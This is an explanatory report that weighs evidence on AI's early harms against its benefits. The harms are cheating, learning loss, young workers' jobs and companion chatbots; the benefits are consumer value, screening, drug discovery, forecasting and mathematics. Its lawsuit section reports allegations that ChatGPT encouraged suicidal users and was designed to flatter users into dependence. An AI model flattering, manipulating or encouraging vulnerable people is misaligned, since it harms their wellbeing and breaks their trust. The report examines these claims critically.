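Cheaper products give more people access to AI's benefits, but not control over how it develops. Suppose that in 2033 an inexpensive drug that AI helped to design cures a common cancer and is available to every patient who needs it, but three companies still decide how AI develops and their owners keep nearly all the profits. Most of the distrust should fade if the main problem was that harms arrived before benefits. If people mainly objected to having no say, they would take the drug and still distrust the companies.

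## What is known about the early harms: cheating, jobs and companion chatbots

The claim that AI's harms came first relies mostly on cheating, lost entry-level jobs and dependence on chatbots. All three became possible on a large scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence that these harms are common and caused by AI is strong for schoolwork, mixed for jobs and thinnest for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Yet the worst alleged outcomes come from conversations of that kind.

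### How many students cheat

Nearly all British undergraduates now use AI for work that counts towards their degree. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, surveys about a thousand of them each year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that the share using generative AI for assessments rose from 53% to 88% in a year. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reported a share of 94% in the next survey.

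These figures don't measure cheating. In the 2025 survey, students mostly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas, all of which they can do honestly. Even so, Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students* notes that 65% of students in the latest survey said assessments had changed significantly in response to AI.

Surveys about cheating are hard to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites large surveys in which high-school students reported little or no increase in dishonest behaviour after ChatGPT's release. It also cites surveys designed to get franker answers, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. These figures don't distinguish students who cheated once from those who cheated every week.

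Both sets of surveys could be right. The share of students who cheat can stay the same while each of them skips far more work, because a student who used to copy a friend's homework and now copies from a chatbot was already counted as cheating before ChatGPT. Students also disagree about what counts as cheating with AI, so some may honestly say they have never cheated.

Rismanchian and colleagues studied students' behaviour rather than their own reports of cheating, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot and get answers within seconds. Its graph problems require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to do with AI. If students were getting answers from chatbots, they would speed up on the word problems but not on the graph problems.

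In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students. Fifth-graders, who are about ten years old and probably have less freedom to use a chatbot, showed no detectable change.

As a check, the researchers compared students who took college placement tests under supervision with those who took them unsupervised. Unsupervised students became about 12% faster at word problems relative to graph problems, while supervised students didn't speed up. If students had become better at maths, both groups should have become faster.

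Some of the students who saved time may have asked a chatbot for an explanation instead of an answer, so we can't tell from the records how many cheated. But students seem to have learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, though the plausible range is wide, from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without chatbots.

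FutureEd describes the supervised result as a fall from about 80% correct to about 60%. The researchers' own estimate, that the odds of a correct answer fell by a quarter, implies a much smaller effect. At 80% correct the odds are 4 to 1, and reducing them by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct, so a five-point fall is the better guide to the size of the effect.

### What AI does to learning

Unlike records of this kind, an experiment can fully rule out other causes. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known one at a large high school in Turkey, and published the first version in 2024 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the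 year's curriculum.

Some students practised with "GPT Base", which worked much like ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers. A third group had no AI. According to the abstract reproduced in downes.ca's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the AI was taken away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group that had never had it, so a class that would otherwise have averaged 60 out of 100 would have averaged about 50.

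Because the researchers assigned the AI at random, the loss can't be due to weaker students choosing to use it. But students took the unaided test in the same session as the practice, so the result applies only to what they learned in 90 minutes, in one subject at one school.

A study of Chinese students suggests that the learning loss from AI can last for years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county for up to 30 months, during which the share using generative AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. After six months of use, students' homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

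The effect on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size. Scores fell by 18% on the college entrance exam and by 24% on the senior high school entrance exam. These exams decide which schools and universities students can attend, so a drop this large could affect the rest of their education. Students may not have noticed the harm at first, because the effect on monthly exams was small in the first month and took up to six months to reach its full size.

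About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, and their homework marks were about what a chatbot would get. Strömberg and colleagues infer that these students had AI do the work. The AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results to non-users. If the AI users who spent that long lost nothing, the average loss of 20% would mean a loss of about 25% among the students who had AI do their homework.

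Students chose when to start using AI, so this was not an experiment. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in new users' scores with changes in the scores of students who never used it, so a lasting difference in ability between the two groups wouldn't distort the result. But a shock that hit students around the time they started using AI could. The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents moving away for work, which might lead their child both to start using AI and to do worse at school. The post adds that the scores of students who don't use AI almost never fall by 20%, so such shocks are unlikely to explain much of the fall.

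The harm may also be shrinking. Five months of AI use lowered exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% in June 2025. Students or teachers may be learning to use AI better, which would make part of this harm temporary.

Other experiments have found that AI helps students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in a random half of the sessions. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 63.5% on average, against 56.3% for the others. They were still about four points ahead a week later, though that result was statistically borderline. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 earlier studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a typical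 student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

The Chinese and American results probably differ because of how long the students worked. In the American study, both groups of undergraduates spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task, could not use AI to leave early, and knew that their pay depended partly on how well they did. The Chinese students worked at home and cut their homework time by 30%. Ordinary homework is more like the Chinese case, and Contractor and Reyes themselves warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

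The way students used AI also mattered. Most of the undergraduates who used it asked for explanations, and they kept most of their advantage on the later test. About 9% had AI do the work for them. Their essays were by far the best in the first session, but a week later, without AI, they wrote no better than students who had never had it. This group probably had fewer than ten people, so its results would be weak evidence alone. The Turkish trial supports the same conclusion with a much larger group, since students who had GPT Tutor later did better than those who had GPT Base.

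Several trials of AI designed for teaching are encouraging too. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in five British secondary schools checked messages drafted by Google's LearnLM model and approved the vast majority without changes. The trial didn't measure long-term learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported another positive result. The harm therefore isn't inevitable. It comes mainly from students using a general chatbot to avoid the work, which is the easiest way to use one.

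### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI can reduce the number of jobs without layoffs. A company that would have hired ten junior programmers might hire six, and the four who miss out never learn why. Such losses are hard to count, and people can easily blame them on the wrong cause.

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up the work. They published their first results in August 2025 and updated them a year later with data up to June 2026.

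From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

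Out of every 100 young workers in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, the more exposed occupations employed about 51 and the rest about 47, or 98 altogether. If the exposed occupations had grown by 10%, as the rest did, they would have employed about 63, so roughly 12 jobs appear to be missing.

The true loss is probably smaller than 12, because the comparison counts some people twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and joins a building firm lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the other group. Total employment of young people in the sample fell by only about 2%, although it rose for every older age group in the same period.

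Some of the data suggest that AI is responsible. Using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring in the technology industry during the pandemic isn't the only cause.

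Other details suggest causes besides AI. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and Covid-19 disrupted the education of many of today's young graduates. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. They point out that this adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, AI's effect is somewhere between 9 and 18 points.

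Exposed jobs had also been changing before ChatGPT. They did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost that advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute about 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 to the end of the pandemic boom. The other 17 points left exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 position, so a return to normal can't explain the whole fall.

National data cast more doubt on the size of the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by about 13 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it grew by about 2 points, which could easily be chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, which may have cut junior hiring more than small ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and say they haven't estimated what AI caused.

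### Remote work as the other suspect

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose explanation Platformer mentioned, estimated that remote work accounts for 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates (New York Fed, 2026). The headline of Rugaber (2026), *New Fed study shows remote work, not AI, is driving higher unemployment*, is a little stronger than that estimate, because AI could account for some of the remaining 36%.

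The study, led by the economist Natalia Emanuel, compared jobs people can do from home with jobs they can't. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed?* reports that in jobs suited to remote work, unemployment among young graduates rose by about one percentage point between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, while it fell slightly among older workers. In other jobs there was little gap between young and old. Emanuel attributes the rise to new graduates' need for training and mentoring, which are harder to provide when nobody is in the office.

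The timing supports her, because companies moved to remote work in 2020, well before most of them could have used ChatGPT. But a language model can also partly do many of the jobs that people can do from home, so a simple comparison between occupations can't separate the two causes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work. Allowing for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points. They also found slower growth for young people in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. However, they report that when Lambert and Schindler (2026) allowed for remote work, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, much of the apparent link between AI and lower hiring disappeared. The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they use different data, so neither settles the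 question.

Emanuel's figures are for unemployment and stop in 2024, while Brynjolfsson's are for employment in particular occupations and run to June 2026. A graduate who wanted an office job and now works in a restaurant isn't unemployed but does add to the shortfall in jobs exposed to AI. So remote work could explain most of the rise in unemployment up to 2024, and AI could explain part of the fall in junior hiring since then.

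### Lost jobs and feared ones

Most workers fear losing their jobs to AI, but it has not happened to them. The ADP sample had about 6% more workers in June 2026 than in November 2022. Employment grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. A 45-year-old accountant may have good reason to worry about the next few years, especially after hearing executives forecast mass job losses, but the payroll records do not yet show such losses.

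The shortfall came from companies hiring fewer people, not from a wave of layoffs. The rate at which workers left their jobs has fallen since 2022, and for young people it fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

This is a reason to be cautious when companies attribute layoffs to AI. An executive may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, rather than admit that sales are poor or that it hired too many people in 2021. Some of these explanations may still be accurate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. A few thousand such layoffs would barely change the national figures.

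The harm to young applicants, such as applying for 200 jobs without an offer, is real even if remote work deserves much of the blame. But people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the sample. Most other adults know about the problem only from the news or from their own children.

### How companion chatbots affect people

In HEPI's latest survey, 15% of British undergraduates used AI for companionship or advice, or because they were lonely, according to Durham University. The share who treat a chatbot as a friend must be smaller, since asking for advice is much more ordinary. Many of these students probably use ChatGPT or another general chatbot instead of a dedicated companion app like Replika.

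Whether talking to chatbots helps or harms people depends partly on what we measure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, treats four outcomes separately: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that ends up harming the person. One outcome can improve while another gets worse. For example, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening might feel less lonely but also stop calling his friends.

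The study reviews earlier research that found both benefits and harms. Even short periods of chatbot use have reduced loneliness, and chatbots may have helped prevent some suicides. But users who become emotionally dependent on Replika often come to believe that the chatbot has needs and feelings they must look after, which can harm their mental health.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy users would probably be lonelier than average even if chatbots had no effect on them. Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, but they can't easily assign someone to become dependent on one. A four-week study may also be too short to detect dependence that builds over years.

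### The lawsuits over deaths

The most serious accusation is that ChatGPT contributed to suicides. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose family sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). According to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology to block users who requested copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

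OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in a November filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing). Both statements could be true even if the conversations made him worse. If the chatbot did send more than 100 such messages, OpenAI also had many opportunities to end the conversations or alert somebody.

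More families have sued since then:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | A San Francisco judge groups 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raine case, so that they can share evidence and legal arguments. |
| April 2026 | A federal judge lets a separate case go ahead over a man who killed his mother and then himself. |
| June 2026 | A Canadian mother sues over her daughter's suicide. Florida also sues OpenAI. |
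| July 2026 | The California cases number about two dozen, and lawyers expect at least 50. |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI. New private suits include one over the death of a 15-year-old. |

Daily Journal reported the January ruling in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and the April ruling in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither ruling decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covers the Canadian case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced the October suits. Swift expects the California litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

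The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause deaths. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed it with the chatbot beforehand. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause another 100 deaths a year, which is terrible but too small a change to stand out in national statistics. If it lowered the risk by 1%, it would save 100 people a year, but nobody could identify them or publicize their cases.

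When a teenager dies after talking to a chatbot, a court can read the conversations. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages the frightened teenager is much better evidence about that death than any statistical average, but it can't prove what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

Eight new state lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and they say that OpenAI designed some models to flatter users and make them dependent. The deception claim may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because the states may only have to show that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading.

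These suits are also more directly about trust than the private ones, because they accuse the company of dishonesty. However, they may end in a settlement before any court decides what ChatGPT did. State attorneys general settled with Meta in August over similar claims about social media and teenagers. If OpenAI settles too, it may pay money and change its products.

### When the evidence arrived

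People formed opinions about all of these harms before there was much evidence. The first version of the Turkish trial appeared about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first payroll study and the Raine lawsuit came at 33 months. A teacher who blamed ChatGPT for bad essays in early 2023 was relying on experience and guesswork but was probably right, while a graduate who blamed it for a failed job search that spring was probably wrong, because the shortfall in young people's jobs was still small and had other likely causes.

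None of these harms has directly reached most adults. Reduced learning comes closest, because nearly all students in some countries use AI, and their parents and teachers notice the results. Strömberg and colleagues cite an American survey in which more than 70% of parents and teachers worried that AI might weaken students' academic skills. If early harms lowered trust across the whole public, it must have been largely because of what people saw happen to others or expected to happen to themselves.

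| Harm | Product available | First sound evidence | Size | Did AI cause it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students learn less when AI does the work | November 2022 | Turkish trial, 2024 | Unaided scores 17% lower in the trial; exam scores 20% lower in China | Yes in the trial, probably in China | Well shown |
| More cheating | November 2022 | ALEKS records, 2026 | 20–34% of college students admit to it in some surveys | Very probably, at least in online maths | Increase likely, scale uncertain |
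| Fewer jobs for young workers | November 2022 | Payroll study, 2025 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs; much smaller in national data | Perhaps partly; remote work is a strong rival | Disputed |
| Job losses across the economy | November 2022 | None by June 2026 | No loss visible in payroll data | Nothing yet to explain | Mostly anticipated |
| Dependence on companion chatbots | Before ChatGPT | Small studies, then a four-week trial in 2025 | No agreed figure; some users benefit | Depends on the user and the chatbot | Disputed |
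| Suicides linked to chatbots | November 2022 for ChatGPT | Lawsuits from August 2025, which are allegations | About two dozen California cases by July 2026 | Courts have yet to decide | Disputed |

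## What benefits have arrived so far

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people who ask where AI's benefits are have overlooked the ones they already have. In *I love AI. Why doesn't everyone?*, republished by Asia Times, he describes chatbots as the "little robot friend" he had always wanted. They tell him how to replace a water filter, find articles he half remembers, proofread his posts and explain tax documents. He admits that they make mistakes fairly regularly, but says this help alone has improved his life enormously, whatever AI later does for productivity or science.

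Smith (2026) wrote a broader defence in October 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, after Krugman argued that AI does nothing for most Americans and called it a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith replied that ordinary people already gain from construction jobs, public revenue, a stronger economy and the products themselves. He also recalled Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. That forecast shows that a very good economist can miss a technology's benefits in its early years, though it doesn't make Krugman wrong about AI.

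The strongest case that AI's benefits have already arrived also explains why people would miss them. DeLong (2026), in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, expects AI's gains to go mostly to users as value they don't pay for, which gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't count. Competition helps keep prices down. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), notes that OpenAI's basic subscription still cost $20 a month after three years, although both it and the free versions had improved substantially. Other benefits reach people through a hospital or a weather service, which has little reason to mention AI. If this is right, the public sees the harms but misses many of the benefits, and so wrongly believes the harms came first.

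### What users would want for giving it up

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice, and neither figure measures how much users benefit.

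*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI tools give American users $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026, the researchers asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, the researchers estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, while the typical (median) user would want $11.48. The annual total is the average multiplied by 12 months and 115.3 million users.

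| Survey | Typical user, per month | Average user, per month | All US users, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.52 | | |
| July 2025 | $2 to $3 | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $11.48 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | | Slightly below March | $183 billion |

The last row comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which attributes the growth since March to new users. The December 2024 survey, which covered only 502 people, found that two years after ChatGPT came out, the typical user would have given up AI for a month for about 50 cents. Collis and Brynjolfsson nevertheless put the total value for 2024 at $97 billion, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), so a minority of users must have received nearly all of it.

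Most American adults under 65 still either don't use generative AI or place little value on it. Out of every 100, about 44 didn't use it when Brynjolfsson and colleagues did their March survey, and another 28 would have given it up for a month for $11.48 or less. The remaining 28 wanted more, and about seven of those would have turned down even $500. The researchers counted those seven at $500 each, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. If every user had valued AI as little as the typical user did, the total would have been about $16 billion. Millions of people share Smith's enthusiasm, but the typical user does not.

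The survey may also have attracted unusually keen users. A quarter of the users surveyed had access to a paid subscription, which would work out at 14% of all adults under 65. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that only about 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers buy some subscriptions and households share others, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the $500 cap lowers the estimate, and people may have forgotten about the AI in their search engine.

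A deeper problem is that the $172 billion is not necessarily all benefit. A student who has a chatbot write every essay would want to be paid to give it up, so the total includes some of the value of cheating. An office worker might refuse to give up AI only because colleagues would keep theirs, even if the whole office had been happier without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out side effects such as addiction and loss of expertise.

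### More code than software

Programmers are among AI's heaviest users, and their work shows how a large gain for the user can become a small one for everyone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not increase.

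A proposed code change is useful to the public only if it ends up in software people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both percentages apply to the same developers, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

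Some of the extra code may be improving existing programs, or running inside companies where nobody counts downloads. Some is probably still waiting for review. Programmers already notice the benefit, but a customer who wanted a better banking app may not have noticed any change.

### Building AI and using it

Smith's point about construction jobs is partly right. Krugman argued that business construction spending was flat despite the AI boom, and that construction makes up only about a third of a data centre's cost. Smith replied that jobs matter more here than spending, and that construction employment had grown since late 2022, both in absolute numbers and as a share of the workforce. Construction workers' real wages had also risen.

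But *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) dates the start of the data centre surge to mid-2024, so the surge can't explain the first part of that growth. The paper also found that business construction other than data centres and power had fallen by 13% in a year, with factory construction down 22%. Some electricians presumably moved from building factories to building data centres. They may well earn more, but the country doesn't gain a whole new job each time one of them moves.

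Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the buildout's overall effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American GDP, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom that came with it raises the estimate to about 0.6%, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman says this is one model's estimate and isn't definitive.

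These gains come from building AI, not from using it. In the model, they would be just as large if the data centres never computed anything useful. Half of the gains also depend on share prices, and Smith wrote in the earlier essay that the rich own almost all American stocks. Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

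The promise of lower living costs depends instead on productivity. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise it a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also judge the effect small so far. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Even Smith, in *Roundup #78*, didn't claim to know whether AI caused the 2025 productivity boom.

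The small effect so far is consistent with the J-curve but does not confirm it. Meanwhile, the buildout has made some things more expensive. Carollo and colleagues confirm that memory chip prices have risen, and in Furman's model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which makes housing harder to finance.

### Seventy-five earlier diagnoses

The evidence is better in medicine, because researchers can run trials. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this routine with one that used AI, in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave every image a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists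 would read it.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had 44% less reading. The numbers in the first row come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

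The fall in cancers between screenings, from 93 cases to 82, was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to check that AI would not raise the number of these cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later or would never have caused trouble. The European panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early should save some lives, though Gommers and colleagues did not count deaths.

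Finding an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women means an earlier diagnosis for about one woman in 700 at each screening, or about 75 of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the examination itself doesn't change, so none of them could have told the difference at the time. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI in Germany's national screening programme.

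The Swedish trial's dates don't fit well with the claim that AI's risks arrive before its benefits. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and 7 December 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a week before enrollment ended. Those 75 women benefited from AI before anyone they knew had used a chatbot to cheat. But the benefit came from software that reads X-rays, not from the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so it is little evidence about whether those companies' promises will come true.

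### A lung drug and an acne cream

Rentosertib is closer to what the developers promised. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this work took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* estimates that it usually takes three to five years.

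The human trials have gone at a more ordinary pace:

- **Phase 1:** 78 healthy volunteers took part in the first trial, and a separate one in China gave similar results on safety.
- **Phase 2a:** 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, as *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes. On the highest dose, the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres. On placebo it fell by 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.
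- **Phase 3:** the first patient received the drug in September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and follow each of them for 52 weeks, according to the financial site 金融界 (2026).

The Phase 2a result is encouraging, since doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres large enough to matter to a patient. But the trial split 71 people into four groups, so the result comes from fewer than 20 patients at the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that gets worse over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. A drug that starts Phase 3 has about a 58% chance of approval (0.655 × 0.883), based on the American averages in Sertkaya and colleagues' data. Before approval, only patients in trials can benefit, and some of them will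 get the placebo.

In Utah, AI already helps patients get existing medicines. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

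Utah's new pilot saves acne patients an appointment, and perhaps the cost of one, and they know that AI was responsible. The benefit is far smaller than a cure for cancer, but it is one that patients can already see. Utah could start quickly because the drugs were already approved and the risk was low. So far the pilot covers one skin condition in one state, which limits how much it can build trust elsewhere.

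### An extra day before the storm

Hurricane forecasting may be the best example of a large benefit from AI so far. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

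For a family on the Gulf coast, this could mean another day to board up the windows and find a hotel inland. A family just outside the storm's path might avoid an expensive evacuation. Both benefits depend on officials acting on the forecast and people believing it. The lives or money saved are harder to measure than the forecast's error in miles. A company the public knows as an AI developer made this model, too. But most people hear the forecast from a television presenter or a phone app, and when it is accurate, they notice only that the storm went where it was predicted to go.

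### The year's mathematics

Scientific discovery is the promise on which AI made the most obvious progress in 2026, at least in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, lists the main results:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. |
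| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids. |
| October | OpenAI publishes 706 significant results at once. |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. |

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before OpenAI's result, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

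In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the points where the zeta function equals zero. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that these points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published a proof of the hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers within about a day, and it passed.

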